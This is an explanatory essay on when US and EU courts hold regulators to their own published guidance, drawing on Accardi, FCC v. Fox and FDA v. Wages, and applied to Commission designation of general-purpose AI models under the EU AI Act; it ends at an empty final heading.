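# Regulators bound by their own published guidance and codes of practice

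## What does it mean for a regulator to be bound by its own guidance?

Regulators publish a lot of guidance, in which they explain how they interpret the law or how they will use their discretion. Guidance is not law, and regulators issue it without going through the procedure for making binding rules. For example, a financial supervisor might explain how it will identify the firms whose collapse would harm everyone else, or a workplace-safety agency might tell its inspectors how to carry out a visit. Firms plan around guidance, often at some expense. Sometimes the regulator then does something different, and a firm goes to court relying on the guidance.

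Courts in the United States and the European Union sometimes side with the firm, though for different reasons and on different conditions. AI companies have a new reason to care about those conditions. On 2 August 2026, the AI Office of the European Commission, the EU's executive, was due to start enforcing the EU's rules on the most advanced AI models, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The Commission can also place individual models in the strictest category itself, and it has published guidelines on how that category works.

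### Binding on whom?

Calling guidance "binding" can mean that firms commit a breach by ignoring it, that courts must accept the regulator's reading of the law, or that the regulator must follow it. A firm that accuses a regulator of breaking its own guidance is relying only on the third meaning, and it can win on that point even if the guidance binds neither firms nor courts.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which concern the EU's AI Act, leave unclear whether the Commission is bound by them. The Commission writes that they are not binding for providers (the companies that develop AI models and put them on the market), and that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority. It also sets out the interpretation "on which it will base its enforcement action", but adds that a case-by-case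 assessment "will always be necessary". This could be a commitment that allows exceptions, or just a prediction of how the Commission will act. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes the Guidelines as "not legally binding" without specifying for whom.

In American law, a court can find guidance invalid because it binds the agency that issued it. Under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, a federal agency must ordinarily publish a proposal and take public comments before it makes a rule with the force of law. Guidance is exempt. To keep agencies from using the exemption to make binding rules, courts apply what *Agency Control and Internally Binding Norms* (2022), a study in the Yale Law Journal, describes as the binding-norm test. Guidance must not impose new rights or obligations, and it must leave the agency and its decision-makers free to exercise discretion. If it fails the test,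 the court treats it as a rule made by the wrong procedure and therefore invalid. In the classic formulation, from a 1974 appeals court case about the Federal Power Commission, an agency that applies a policy statement must be ready to defend the policy as if it had never issued the statement.

The more firmly an agency promises to follow its guidance, the stronger the argument that the guidance was an unlawful rule all along. Its lawyers will therefore want a disclaimer on the front page saying that the guidance is not binding, and they will cite it first when a firm later tries to hold the agency to the text.

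It also matters who inside the agency has to obey. *Agency Control and Internally Binding Norms* draws on manuals, court filings and interviews to compare three US agencies that deal with employment discrimination, workplace safety and immigration. Officials at each believed that guidance has to bind frontline staff, since otherwise two inspectors would treat the same workplace differently. Some courts have refused to let guidance bind even frontline staff. A milder view is that it can bind inspectors as long as someone higher up remains free to depart from it. That seems sensible for inspectors, but it doesn't help much with the decisions at issue here, which come from the top of the organisation. There, the people who want to ignore the guidance could also rewrite it, and the question is whether they have to rewrite it first.

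### Statutes, rules, guidance and codes

How much a document binds its issuer depends partly on what sort of document it is.

Statutes rank highest. Congress passes them in the United States, and the Parliament and the Council usually adopt them together in the EU. The EU's AI Act is a statute in this sense. A regulator cannot depart from a statute, however good its reasons.

Below the statute come rules that the regulator makes itself under powers from the legislature. In the United States these are legislative rules, which bind the public and which the agency normally makes after notice and comment. The nearest EU equivalent for present purposes is the delegated act. As van Dam (2020), in *Guidance documents of the European Commission in the Dutch legal order*, explains, the legislature can empower the Commission to supplement or amend "non-essential elements" of a statute, and can keep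 the right to object to the result or to take the power back. (There are also implementing acts, which the Commission adopts under the eye of committees from the member states.)

Guidance has a much weaker formal basis in the EU. The Treaties do not mention it or set out a procedure for issuing it. They refer only to recommendations and opinions, which have no binding force. The Commission developed the practice over time, and legislation occasionally requires it to issue guidance, as the AI Act does. Van Dam notes that the Court of Justice has barred the Commission from using guidance to impose new obligations.

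Van Dam also borrows a distinction from the legal scholar Linda Senden between guidance that explains how the Commission thinks a provision should be read and guidance that explains how it will use its own discretion in individual cases. The second kind is common in competition law and in the control of state subsidies. The Commission cannot really promise that its reading of the law will stand, because a court that thinks the reading wrong will discard it, but it can keep a promise about how it will use discretion that the law gives it. The AI Guidelines contain both kinds of guidance.

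The AI Act shows why the type of document matters. Under Article 51, the Commission can change the Act's numerical threshold for the most advanced models by delegated act, but not by publishing new guidelines. It doesn't need a delegated act to change how its existing guidelines describe its own approach.

The last type of document is the code of practice, which outsiders help draft, the regulator endorses, and firms choose whether to sign. Independent experts submitted the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to the Commission on 10 July 2025, according to the Commission's notice *Learn more about the guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Providers can rely on such a code to show that they comply with the Act, at least until a formal European standard exists. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance.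 A code therefore consists mostly of firms' commitments. It is much less clear whether endorsing the code commits the regulator to anything, since the regulator didn't write it alone.

### What a court can do about it

Suppose the firm wins. It may get less than it hoped for.

In the United States, the Administrative Procedure Act directs courts to "set aside" agency action that is arbitrary or contrary to law. A court that does this cancels the decision and normally sends the matter back to the agency, which is called a remand. Sometimes a court remands the matter but leaves the decision in force while the agency corrects its reasoning, usually because the flaw seems fixable and canceling the decision would cause disruption.

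In the EU, a firm challenges a Commission decision by asking the General Court to annul it, with an appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. If the challenge succeeds, the court declares the decision void, and the Commission must take whatever measures the judgment requires. EU judges may also have the power to change the amount of a fine themselves.

Judges in either system will not normally make the regulator's decision for it. If a firm wins because the regulator skipped part of its own test, the regulator can usually carry out the missing part and reach the same result with better reasons. The win can still help the firm, because a new decision can take years, during which the facts or the regulator's leadership may change.

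### Designation, and why forecasts are different

The decisions of interest here are designations, in which a regulator places a named firm, platform or AI model in a category with extra legal duties. Some designations require little more than counting. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms and search engines. *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026) calls this "a fairly simple calculation". The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT had reported 159 million. The Commission designated Roblox, the games platform, on the same day, with roughly 48 million. In ChatGPT's case the Commission also had to judge that a chatbot counts as a search engine, but any dispute over the size of its audience would be about a specific number.

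Other designations rest on a forecast. The US Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) can designate a non-bank firm as systemically important because the firm's distress could threaten the financial system. In *MetLife v. FSOC* (2016), it lost a case over such a designation, partly because of its own guidance. These forecasts are very hard to test because the harm hasn't happened. If the extra duties work, it may never happen, and nobody will be able to say whether the regulator was right or merely cautious. Judges are badly placed to redo the forecast, and they tend to defer to regulators on predictions that need technical expertise.

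Judges can, however, check the method. If the regulator announced in advance which factors it would consider and in what order, a judge with no training in finance or machine learning can check whether the decision matches the announcement. The firm can do the same before it spends money on a challenge. Without published criteria, a court can review little except whether the forecast was absurd. This is why so much of the litigation over predictive designations is about guidance, even when the firm's real objection is to the prediction.

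### How the AI Act sorts models

The AI Act covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into many products. Some of these models count as posing systemic risk, meaning a risk that is specific to the most capable models and can have a significant impact across the EU market. The impact may come from the model's reach, or from harm to such things as public health and fundamental rights. That harm can be actual or "reasonably foreseeable", so the definition includes predicted harm.

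Under Article 51, a model can acquire this status by having high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because these are hard to measure directly, the Act uses training computation as a proxy. A model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps, counts as having such capabilities unless its provider shows otherwise. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, and may include arguments that its model is an exception. The model can acquire the status without a Commission decision.

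Alternatively, the Commission may designate a model that has equivalent capabilities or an equivalent impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. It must take into account the criteria in Annex XIII, which include the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the quality or size of the training data, the computation used in training and the kinds of input and output the model handles. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds examples such as the number of users, the model's autonomy and the tools it can access, and describes the decision as an "overall assessment". The Act gives no formula for combining these factors. The power exists so that a model trained with well under 10^25 operations can still qualify.

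The European Commission states in the Guidelines that it does not take high-impact capabilities to mean a fixed level, which further complicates any attempt to hold it to a fixed standard. "The most advanced models" in 2026 are not those of 2025, so two models with the same abilities could get different treatment a year apart without any change of policy.

Under Article 55, the provider of a model with this status must evaluate it, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. If the Commission designated the model under the Annex XIII criteria, the provider can ask for a reassessment only after six months, and only for reasons that have arisen since the decision.

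### A test with a missing step

Imagine a regulator that may designate data-centre companies whose failure would cause widespread harm. It publishes guidance under which it will first assess how likely a company is to fail and then how far the damage would spread. Two years later, it designates a company. The decision contains eighty pages on how far the damage would spread and nothing on how likely the company is to fail. The statute requires neither step, and the guidance is still on the regulator's website.

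A US court would ask whether the two-step test is the sort of procedure that an agency must follow, under the Accardi doctrine, while it remains in force. If the test is only a statement of policy, the court would turn to inconsistency review and ask whether the agency admitted that it was departing from its earlier position and explained why.

An EU court would start with self-limitation, asking whether the regulator narrowed its discretion by publishing the test and, if so, whether it had good reasons to depart from it here. If the company also pleaded legitimate expectations, the court would ask whether the regulator had given it precise, unconditional and consistent assurances that both steps would come first, and whether the company had relied on them.

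In both places, the regulator's lawyers could fall back on the argument that the first step would have gone against the company anyway. The court would have to consider whether that is true, and whether the regulator may argue it for the first time before a judge.

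## When will a US court make an agency follow its own rules?

A US agency has to follow its own legislative rules. Judge Kenneth Starr, writing for the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) in *Reuters Ltd. v. F.C.C.* (1986), called this a precept that "lies at the foundation of the modern administrative state". Courts find it much harder to say whether the same principle covers manuals, memoranda and policy statements. Much of the confusion goes back to the case that gave the Accardi doctrine its name, in which the Supreme Court never quite explained why a regulation bound the official who wrote it.

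### The Attorney General's list

Joseph Accardi, an Italian, entered the United States by train from Canada in 1932 without a visa or inspection, which made him deportable. The government began proceedings against him in 1947. A year later he applied for "suspension of deportation", which a statute allowed the Attorney General to grant to certain people of good moral character. Under the Attorney General's own regulations, other officials ruled on these applications first: a hearing officer, then the Commissioner of Immigration, then the Board of Immigration Appeals. The Attorney General appointed the Board's members and could remove them at any time, but the regulations required the Board to exercise the same discretion that the statute gave him.

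In October 1952, before the Board had ruled on Accardi's case, the Attorney General told reporters he intended to deport "unsavory characters". According to Accardi, the Attorney General also drew up a confidential list of a hundred names, including Accardi's, and had it circulated to the Board. The Board turned Accardi down in April 1953, and he went to court and lost. Four days before he was due to leave the country, his wife filed a second petition, which argued that the list had made a fair decision impossible.

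Accardi won *United States ex rel. Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954) in the U.S. Supreme Court by five votes to four. Justice Tom Clark reasoned that an official with discretion must decide according to his own understanding and conscience, and that this applied to the Board as much as to the Attorney General. While the regulations stood, the Attorney General had given up any power to "sidestep the Board or dictate its decision". He had other ways to get the result he wanted, including a power under the regulations to call up a case and review the Board's decision openly.

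Justice Robert Jackson, dissenting for four justices, thought the majority had turned an office arrangement into a legal right. He compared suspension of deportation to a pardon, which courts do not supervise. Congress had given the decision to the Attorney General alone, the Board existed only because he had created it, and its refusal was legally his. Jackson thought it made no difference that the Attorney General had "overinfluenced members of his own staff". A version of this objection comes up whenever a firm complains that an agency's leaders ignored a document they could have withdrawn at any time.

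The Court gave Accardi only a chance to prove his allegation before a trial judge. If he succeeded, he would get a new hearing before the Board, which he might still lose. He did not get the new hearing, because the trial judge heard the Board's members testify and found that they had made up their own minds. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that finding in *Shaughnessy v. United States ex rel. Accardi* (1955). The evidence showed that there had been no list as such, and that only one Board member clearly knew before the decision that the deportation programme covered Accardi. Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, thought the Attorney General had plainly prejudged the case and that it was bad practice to question officials about their mental processes. A firm complaining that a written decision skipped a step has an easier time than Accardi did, because it can point to the decision itself.

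### What the later cases added and cut back

In *Wilkinson v. Legal Services Corp.* (1998), Judge Joyce Hens Green of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia reviewed earlier cases, including *Service v. Dulles* (1957) and *Vitarelli v. Seaton* (1959). In both, the government had dismissed an employee over vague suspicions of Communist sympathies, and neither man had a legal right to keep his job. Congress had given the Secretary of State very wide discretion to dismiss people like Service, but the State Department had adopted regulations with stricter procedures and standards. The Supreme Court held that the Secretary had to follow them as long as they "remained unchanged", even though he had not been required to adopt them. In Vitarelli's case, the Interior Department had broken its own procedures in at least three ways. Justice Felix Frankfurter wrote that "he who takes the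 procedural sword shall perish with that sword". Vitarelli got his job back, although the Secretary of the Interior could promptly dismiss him again.

*Service* matters for designation because the Court spoke of the department's substantive standards as well as its procedures, and a regulator's published account of how it will analyse a firm is partly substantive.

The Court narrowed the doctrine in *American Farm Lines v. Black Ball Freight Service* (1970). It held that an agency may relax procedural rules that it adopted "for the orderly transaction of business", and that a party can challenge this only by showing substantial prejudice. Mastrodimos (2023), in *Self-Imposed Agency Deadlines*, reads the case as confining the doctrine to rules that give individuals important procedural benefits. Since the decision, lawyers have had a reason to argue about whether the steps in an agency's guidance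 protect the firm or only help the agency organize its work.

*Morton v. Ruiz* (1974) concerned an agency manual, which is less formal than a regulation. Ruiz, a Papago Indian, had left his reservation in Arizona for an Indian community a short distance away. When a strike shut the mine where he worked, the Bureau of Indian Affairs refused him assistance because its manual limited benefits to people living on reservations. The manual also required the Bureau to publish its eligibility rules, and the Bureau had not published this one. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Ruiz because the Administrative Procedure Act required publication, and added that the Bureau had broken its own internal procedures. Where the rights of individuals are at stake, the Court wrote, "it is incumbent upon agencies to follow their own procedures", even if those are stricter than the law requires.

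Lawyers have quoted that sentence ever since to argue that manuals bind agencies. Watson (2013), in *Disability Claims, Guidance Documents, and the Problem of Nonlegislative Rules*, dismisses it as dictum, a remark the Court did not need for its result, since the breach of the Act was enough to invalidate the restriction. The Court held the Bureau to the manual's publication requirement but would not let it use the manual's residence requirement against Ruiz. This uneven treatment makes sense if a document can bind the agency without binding the public, and it helps explain why judges cite *Ruiz* on both sides of the argument.

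In *United States v. Caceres* (1979), the Supreme Court gave no remedy for a breach of a regulation that the government admitted. The Internal Revenue Service required its agents to get authorisation before recording conversations with someone under investigation. Agents recorded Caceres without it, and he asked the court to exclude the recordings from his trial for bribery. The Supreme Court allowed them, since Caceres had not relied on the regulation and the breach had made no discernible difference to how the agency treated him. *Caceres* is weaker authority against a firm that challenges a designation, because the firm wants the court to cancel a decision the agency made in breach of its rules, whereas Caceres wanted to exclude evidence of a crime.

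The Supreme Court has shown little interest in the doctrine since, but lower courts have kept using it. Mastrodimos finds it in tax prosecutions, immigration proceedings, employment disputes and suits over deadlines that agencies set for themselves.

### Why does the agency have to obey?

None of these opinions settled the legal basis of the doctrine. That basis matters in practice because it affects which documents a court will hold an agency to.

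One possible legal basis for the duty is the Constitution's Due Process Clause, which bars the federal government from taking life, liberty or property without due process of law. The majority in *Accardi* promised Accardi "that due process required by the regulations", which sounds constitutional. But the employees in *Service* and *Vitarelli* had no protected interest in their jobs, and in the 1970s the Court described *Accardi* and *Service* as federal administrative law rather than constitutional law. Judge Green also pointed out in *Wilkinson* that if every breach of a voluntary rule were a breach of the Constitution, an agency would do something legally worse by ignoring its own rule than by ignoring an Act of Congress.

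The Administrative Procedure Act seems a more promising basis for the principle, since courts already use it to set aside unlawful agency action, but it fits the early cases badly. Accardi did not sue under the Act. He brought a habeas corpus petition, the traditional challenge to unlawful custody. The Court ignored the Act in *Service* and *Vitarelli*, and in 1963 it applied the same principle to a congressional committee, which the Act does not cover.

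The Act also excludes review of decisions that the law commits entirely to an agency's discretion. In a 1988 case about the CIA, the Supreme Court left open whether a court can enforce an agency's promise to hold a hearing before making such a decision. Krent (1997), in *Reviewing Agency Action for Inconsistency with Prior Rules and Regulations*, found that courts often review these decisions when an agency has limited its own discretion by rule, because they can measure the decision against the rule. He thought this perverse, since an agency that writes nothing down escapes review although it probably needs watching more.

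On a third view, the agency must obey because the rule is law. Merrill (2006), in *The Accardi Principle*, finds that the Supreme Court has hinted at three different sources for the doctrine, and he proposes to tie it to the criteria for legislative rules. As Mastrodimos describes Merrill's argument, a legislative rule gets its force from a power that Congress delegated, so it works like a statute, which binds the people who make and enforce it as well as everyone else. Merrill concedes that he cannot trace this to any specific legal text and treats it as a background assumption of the legal system. Mastrodimos adds an argument from the separation of powers. Agencies both write and apply rules, which gives them an obvious temptation to exempt themselves, and courts are there to stop that.

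If Merrill is right, guidance falls outside the Accardi doctrine almost by definition, and a firm would have to rely on inconsistency review instead. Judge Green's view could bring some guidance within the doctrine. She called the doctrine a constitutional hybrid because the Constitution requires officials to obey the law, but the claim arises under the particular rule they broke. She counted rules that never went through a formal procedure as "law" if the agency had intended to bind itself by them.

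A practical argument supports Merrill's position. Magill (2009), in *Agency Self-Regulation*, explains why an agency might welcome the doctrine. An agency's promises are not worth much, since its next leadership can ignore them, but the courts decide whether to enforce its rules, so a promise in a rule is easier to believe. An agency that wants firms to believe it can therefore write a regulation. If it chose guidance instead, it may have wanted to keep its options open, and a court that enforces the guidance overrides that choice. However, the D.C. Circuit has enforced documents well below the level of a regulation.

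### Which documents below a regulation count?

In 1978 the Law Enforcement Assistance Administration (LEAA), part of the Justice Department, and ACTION, a federal agency for volunteers, set up a joint grant programme for crime prevention. They explained how it would work in a memorandum of agreement, a notice in the Federal Register (the government's official journal), a guideline manual and a memorandum on how to select applicants. Massachusetts Fair Share applied for money to prevent arson in Boston. The heads of both agencies chose the group as one of eleven finalists, subject to resolving some minor issues.

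LEAA then kept investigating alone. It brought in a lawyer who had not worked on the programme and drafted a letter rejecting the application on six grounds. ACTION's director refused to sign it. LEAA treated the application as rejected anyway, and the group sued.

In *Massachusetts Fair Share v. Law Enforcement Assistance Administration* (1985), the D.C. Circuit ruled for the group because LEAA had rejected its application without the joint decision that the agencies' procedures required. All the basic documents called for joint decisions, and under the manual both agency heads would approve or disapprove each application. The judges held that these procedures "command the same respect" as the internal rules that earlier courts had enforced, citing cases about a personnel manual, a weekly bulletin, an agency's "usual practice" and a news release describing instructions to special agents.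 They did not consider whether LEAA's six grounds for rejection were sound, because LEAA had no power to decide alone.

A firm could hardly hope for a better precedent, but LEAA made the case easy. It did not argue that any of the documents let it act alone, and at the hearing it dropped its claim that a statute did. The opinion also mentions no disclaimer.

#### Did the agency mean to bind itself?

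Disclaimers matter because later courts in Washington have asked whether the agency intended the document to bind it. The plaintiff in *Wilkinson* was the first inspector general of the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid for the poor. When its board decided not to renew his contract, he complained that it had skipped the performance evaluations set out in the personnel manual. Judge Green agreed that the Accardi doctrine applied to the corporation and that a personnel manual can bind an agency, but Wilkinson lost on the facts. The manual contained a disclaimer that its policies were not intended to give employees any rights, and the board had never used the evaluation procedure for the corporation's president, the only other officer who reported directly to it. Judge Green also found that evaluations would not have saved Wilkinson's job, because he and the board disagreed about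 what an inspector general was for.

An agency can easily add a disclaimer to its guidance, but the disclaimer may not protect it if it consistently treats the guidance as binding. In *Wilkinson*, the agency's practice matched its disclaimer, but Judge Green noted that a consistent course of conduct can itself create a binding rule. A firm would have a better case against an agency that disclaimed its guidance and then followed it in every decision for ten years. Even so, Judge Green gave agencies considerable freedom to decide whether a provision is binding law or mere policy, and a firm that has to argue against the plain words of the document is at a serious disadvantage.

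#### Mandatory wording

Judges also consider whether a rule's wording is mandatory. Mastrodimos describes a regulation under which the head of the Environmental Protection Agency "shall propose" controls on toxic pollution from vehicles by July 2003. The agency missed the deadline and argued that the schedule was discretionary because the statute only told it to revise its rules "from time to time". In 2005 a federal trial court in Washington rejected that argument because "shall" creates a duty.

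But "shall" doesn't always bind an agency. In 1996 the D.C. Circuit excused the Occupational Safety and Health Administration for missing its own deadline on second-hand smoke in workplaces, even though the regulation setting it used the word. The judges thought the agency had adopted its timetable "merely to set goals". They had already held that the deadlines Congress set for the agency were not mandatory, and it seemed odd to them to treat the agency's own deadlines more strictly. Guidance in which an agency "intends" or "expects" to do something gives a firm an even weaker case than a regulation like this one.

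#### Whose rights does the document protect?

The courts have disagreed most openly over HALLEX, a manual for the Social Security Administration staff and judges who handle disability claims. Watson compares two cases from 2000. In *Newton v. Apfel*, the agency's Appeals Council had rejected a claimant's request for review with a form letter, although under HALLEX it should have addressed her new evidence specifically. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, relied on the sentence from *Ruiz* and held that the agency had to follow the manual. The claimant's argument about the manual still failed because the new evidence did not concern the period for which she claimed benefits. Trial courts in Texas and Louisiana have since sent cases back to the agency over breaches that harmed claimants.

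In *Moore v. Apfel*, a man complained that his case had gone back to the same judge after a second remand, although HALLEX called for a different one. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, held that HALLEX could not bind the agency because it was not a legislative rule and had not gone through the procedure for making one. The court therefore refused to consider whether the agency's departure from HALLEX had harmed him. It took this reasoning from an earlier case about fifty-three imported parrots and a customs manual.

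By Watson's count, the Third and Sixth Circuits had joined the Ninth, and only the Fifth firmly disagreed. Gray (2014) blames the split on "unclear, decades-old Supreme Court precedent", which seems fair.

Watson shows that neither decision is very well reasoned. The Fifth Circuit relied on an earlier case about Social Security Rulings, but a regulation expressly makes those rulings binding on the agency, and no regulation does that for HALLEX. The Ninth Circuit decided whether the agency had to follow HALLEX by asking whether it was a legislative rule, and did not mention *Ruiz*. Watson would ask whether a document reasonably invites people to rely on it. HALLEX fails that test because it is written for the agency's own staff. Guidance for firms on how a regulator will decide whether to designate them should do much better, since firms are the intended readers.

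In January 2021, the Seventh Circuit considered in *Zelaya Diaz v. Rosen* whether internal memoranda can bind an agency under *Accardi*. Hector Zelaya Diaz wanted an immigration judge to close his deportation case administratively so that he could seek relief under a newer law, and he argued that several memoranda made the closure mandatory. The court disagreed, writing that the doctrine covers regulations and "some other formally adopted procedures", but generally not internal memoranda, at least when the agency neither designed them to protect individual rights nor intended them to have the force of law.

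Zelaya still won. The Board of Immigration Appeals had listed six factors for these decisions in a published precedent and refined them in a later one. In 2018 the Attorney General declared that immigration judges generally had no power to close cases this way, and the Board turned Zelaya down without considering the factors. The Seventh Circuit had already held the Attorney General's directive unlawful because the regulations gave immigration judges broad authority over their cases. The old precedents therefore applied again, and the Board had to consider the factors. The Board and the immigration judge, not the court, would decide how to weigh them.

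The court held that a set of memoranda did not bind the agency but that a list of factors in the agency's own precedents did, even though those factors left it free to reach almost any result. A firm that faces designation under a multi-factor test could likewise ask for a decision that addresses every factor, however the regulator weighs them. It would need to show that the list is closer in status to the agency's precedents than to its memoranda.

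#### Would it have made any difference?

Finally, courts will not make an agency redo a procedure it breached if the result is certain to be the same, as Judge Green noted in *Wilkinson*. But she also cited a D.C. Circuit ruling that an error is not harmless just because the complaining party seemed unlikely to win.

The imaginary regulator promised to assess how likely a data-centre company was to fail, then designated one without doing so. The company could argue that the guidance was public, was addressed to firms and committed the regulator to a specific step before any firm took on costly duties. The regulator might reply that *Ruiz* was about the rights of individuals, but Massachusetts Fair Share was an organisation and won. The regulator would also struggle to prove that the missing step made no difference, because nobody could say with much confidence what the assessment would have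 found.

A disclaimer would be the company's main problem. If the regulator had printed one and had departed from the test in earlier cases, a court following *Wilkinson* would probably find that the regulator never meant to bind itself. Even if the company won on that point, the regulator could still withdraw the guidance. The Attorney General had to obey his regulations only while they remained in force. An agency must normally go through notice and comment again to repeal a legislative rule, but it can often withdraw guidance much faster.

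Krent tentatively preferred a different approach for decisions that courts would otherwise leave alone. Judges would ask whether the agency's departure from its earlier position was a deliberate policy choice, but would not hold it to that position. Courts ask a similar question in inconsistency review, for which the leading case is *FCC v. Fox* (2009). In that kind of review, the firm does not have to prove that the guidance was binding.

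## Can a US agency depart from its guidance if it explains why?

Usually it can. In inconsistency review, the outcome depends on the agency's reasons. The agency may abandon its earlier position, even while deciding a particular firm's case, as long as it admits the change and justifies it. Good reasons don't help the agency much under the Accardi doctrine, which requires the firm to show that the agency broke a rule still in force.

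This kind of review has a clearer legal basis than *Accardi*. It rests on the Administrative Procedure Act's ban on arbitrary action. In 1983 the Supreme Court read that ban as requiring an agency to examine the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation for what it does. An agency that drops a position without comment does not meet that requirement. The Court now calls this the change-in-position doctrine.

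### How the test works

The modern test comes from *FCC v. Fox* (2009), a Supreme Court case about swearing on television. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had once tolerated a passing expletive if the speaker did not mean it literally, but in a later case it announced that even a single use could count as indecent. The Court held that a change of policy does not always need closer scrutiny than a new policy. An agency must ordinarily show that it knows it is changing position and has good reasons for the new policy, but it does not have to convince a judge that the new policy is better than the old one. The FCC had openly acknowledged the change, and it won.

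A court first has to find that the agency changed an existing policy. The Supreme Court has found a change where an agency rescinded a regulation, widened its enforcement (as the FCC did) or gave up a practice it had followed for decades. If the court finds no change, the challenge fails.

If an agency has changed its position, the court checks whether it knew it was doing so. Under *Fox*, an agency may not depart from a policy silently or disregard it. The court then examines the agency's reasons, and an explanation that would be enough for a new policy is normally enough here. Reed Shaw, a lawyer at Governing for Impact, points out in Notice & Comment's *The Change-in-Position Doctrine After Centro de Trabajadores (D.C. Cir.)* that the agency owes a more detailed justification if its new policy rests on factual findings that contradict those behind the old one. A regulator that once found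 a type of business harmless and now wants to designate it as dangerous would have to address its earlier findings.

An agency that changes a longstanding policy must also take into account the "serious reliance interests" the policy may have created. The Supreme Court wrote this in *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2016), a case about overtime pay at car dealerships. The industry had relied on the old policy for decades.

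*DHS v. Regents of the University of California* (2020) concerned Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals, a programme which let people who had entered the country unlawfully as children ask the government to defer their deportation. The Department of Homeland Security ended it abruptly. The Supreme Court ruled against the department for failing to consider how people had relied on the programme or whether to phase it out. Shaw explains that this was a failing even if the department was right that the programme had been unlawful all along. An agency in this position must find out whether anyone relied on the policy and how seriously, and weigh that against its other concerns. It may still decide that the other concerns matter more.

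The government had created the programme by memorandum rather than by regulation. Emerson had already explained, in *The Claims of Official Reason* (2019), how such an informal document could matter. On this account, guidance gives officials a strong reason to act in a certain way without compelling them to. People make plans and investments based on it, so the agency must weigh their reliance before rescinding the guidance, even though the guidance never bound the agency.

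### The e-cigarette applications

The Supreme Court's *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments, LLC* (2025) is the fullest recent treatment of this question. Under a 2009 statute, nobody may sell a new tobacco product without permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must refuse unless the applicant shows that the product is "appropriate for the protection of the public health". In 2016 FDA declared that e-cigarettes were tobacco products. Almost all of them were new, so they became illegal to sell without permission, but FDA delayed enforcement so that manufacturers could apply. More than 500 companies applied to sell over 6.5 million products. Two of the applicants, Triton Distribution and Vapetasia, made bottled nicotine liquids with names like Killer Kustard Blueberry.

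The FDA had spent about two years advising applicants on what to submit. In slides at a public meeting in 2018, it said it would require no specific studies. In guidance from 2019, it wrote that long-term studies were unnecessary and that other valid scientific evidence might be enough, although it considered literature reviews "a less robust form of support". Applicants could choose which products to compare theirs with if they justified the choice. In 2020 it announced that it would focus enforcement on flavoured products sold in cartridges, which Triton and Vapetasia did not make. It also urged applicants to send marketing plans showing how they would keep their products away from minors, and in a proposed rule it called these plans "critical" to its review.

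The large number of applications seems to have changed FDA's approach. In July 2021 an internal FDA memorandum called it a "fatal flaw" for an application to contain neither a randomised controlled trial nor a longitudinal cohort study, which follows the same people over time. A second memorandum in August allowed other robust evidence, but FDA withdrew it eight days later. FDA then turned down both companies because they had not shown, by a trial, a cohort study or anything else it thought reliable, that their flavoured liquids had benefits over tobacco-flavoured ones. It had not looked at their marketing plans, "for the sake of efficiency".

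The full Fifth Circuit held that FDA had imposed new requirements on the companies without warning. The Supreme Court unanimously vacated that decision. Justice Samuel Alito went through the guidance topic by topic and found that, on most topics, FDA had not changed its position because it had never clearly taken one.

On scientific evidence, he had trouble finding "in all this verbiage" any specific commitment. FDA had said that it might accept other evidence but warned that it would have to be rigorous. Both companies relied on a literature review, which concluded that there was not enough evidence to tell whether flavours help people stop smoking. Vapetasia also sent a survey in which 83 per cent of respondents credited e-cigarettes with helping them quit, but FDA found that the survey wasn't adequately tied to Vapetasia's own flavoured products.

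The Court accepted that FDA had never explicitly told applicants to compare sweet flavours with tobacco flavour. But it thought the requirement followed predictably from FDA's earlier advice about comparisons and about the appeal of sweet flavours to young people. It also noted that the companies' own applications contained many such comparisons, which suggested that they had understood what FDA wanted. This is a little hard on the applicants, because their argument that they lacked notice failed partly because they had correctly guessed the requirement.

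FDA had listed cartridges as a priority without promising to leave other products alone. The companies may have believed they stood a better chance than cartridge makers, but the Court held that a belief about how an agency will probably use its enforcement discretion is not a serious reliance interest. A firm that hoped to escape designation because the regulator's guidance seemed aimed at someone else would have the same difficulty. It would have a stronger case if it had spent money restructuring its business around a published criterion.

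Alito wrote that FDA had been "unable or unwilling to say in clear and specific terms" what applicants had to provide. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result but objected to that description. She thought FDA had reasonably given manufacturers some flexibility, and that nobody should have been surprised that it wanted rigorous evidence.

#### The unread marketing plans

FDA had called the marketing plans critical but then declined to read them. In the Supreme Court, it did not contest that this was an error, but argued that the error was harmless because it had since read other manufacturers' nearly identical plans and rejected those applications too. The Fifth Circuit had rejected this argument, reasoning that an error is harmless only if the law required the agency to reach the same result.

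The Supreme Court thought that view too strict, because sending a case back would be pointless if the agency had made many findings, only one was unsound, and the error clearly had no bearing on the result. But the Court also doubted FDA's argument. A court should normally send back a decision that rests on a bad reason, even if there is a strong possibility that the agency will reach the same result for a better one. FDA could not cite a Supreme Court case that had excused a legal error because of a later decision about someone else. The Court left the Fifth Circuit to reconsider the question. The Regulatory Review's *Recent E-Cigarette Decision Leaves Unanswered Questions* (2025) observes that the limits of the harmless-error rule remain unclear.

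The imaginary regulator that designated a data-centre company without assessing how likely the company was to fail would have trouble defending the change, because nothing in its decision shows that it knew it was leaving out half of its own test. After *Wages*, a court can consider the argument that the missing step would have made no difference, but a strong possibility of the same result will not normally be enough.

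### Does the test cover guidance at all?

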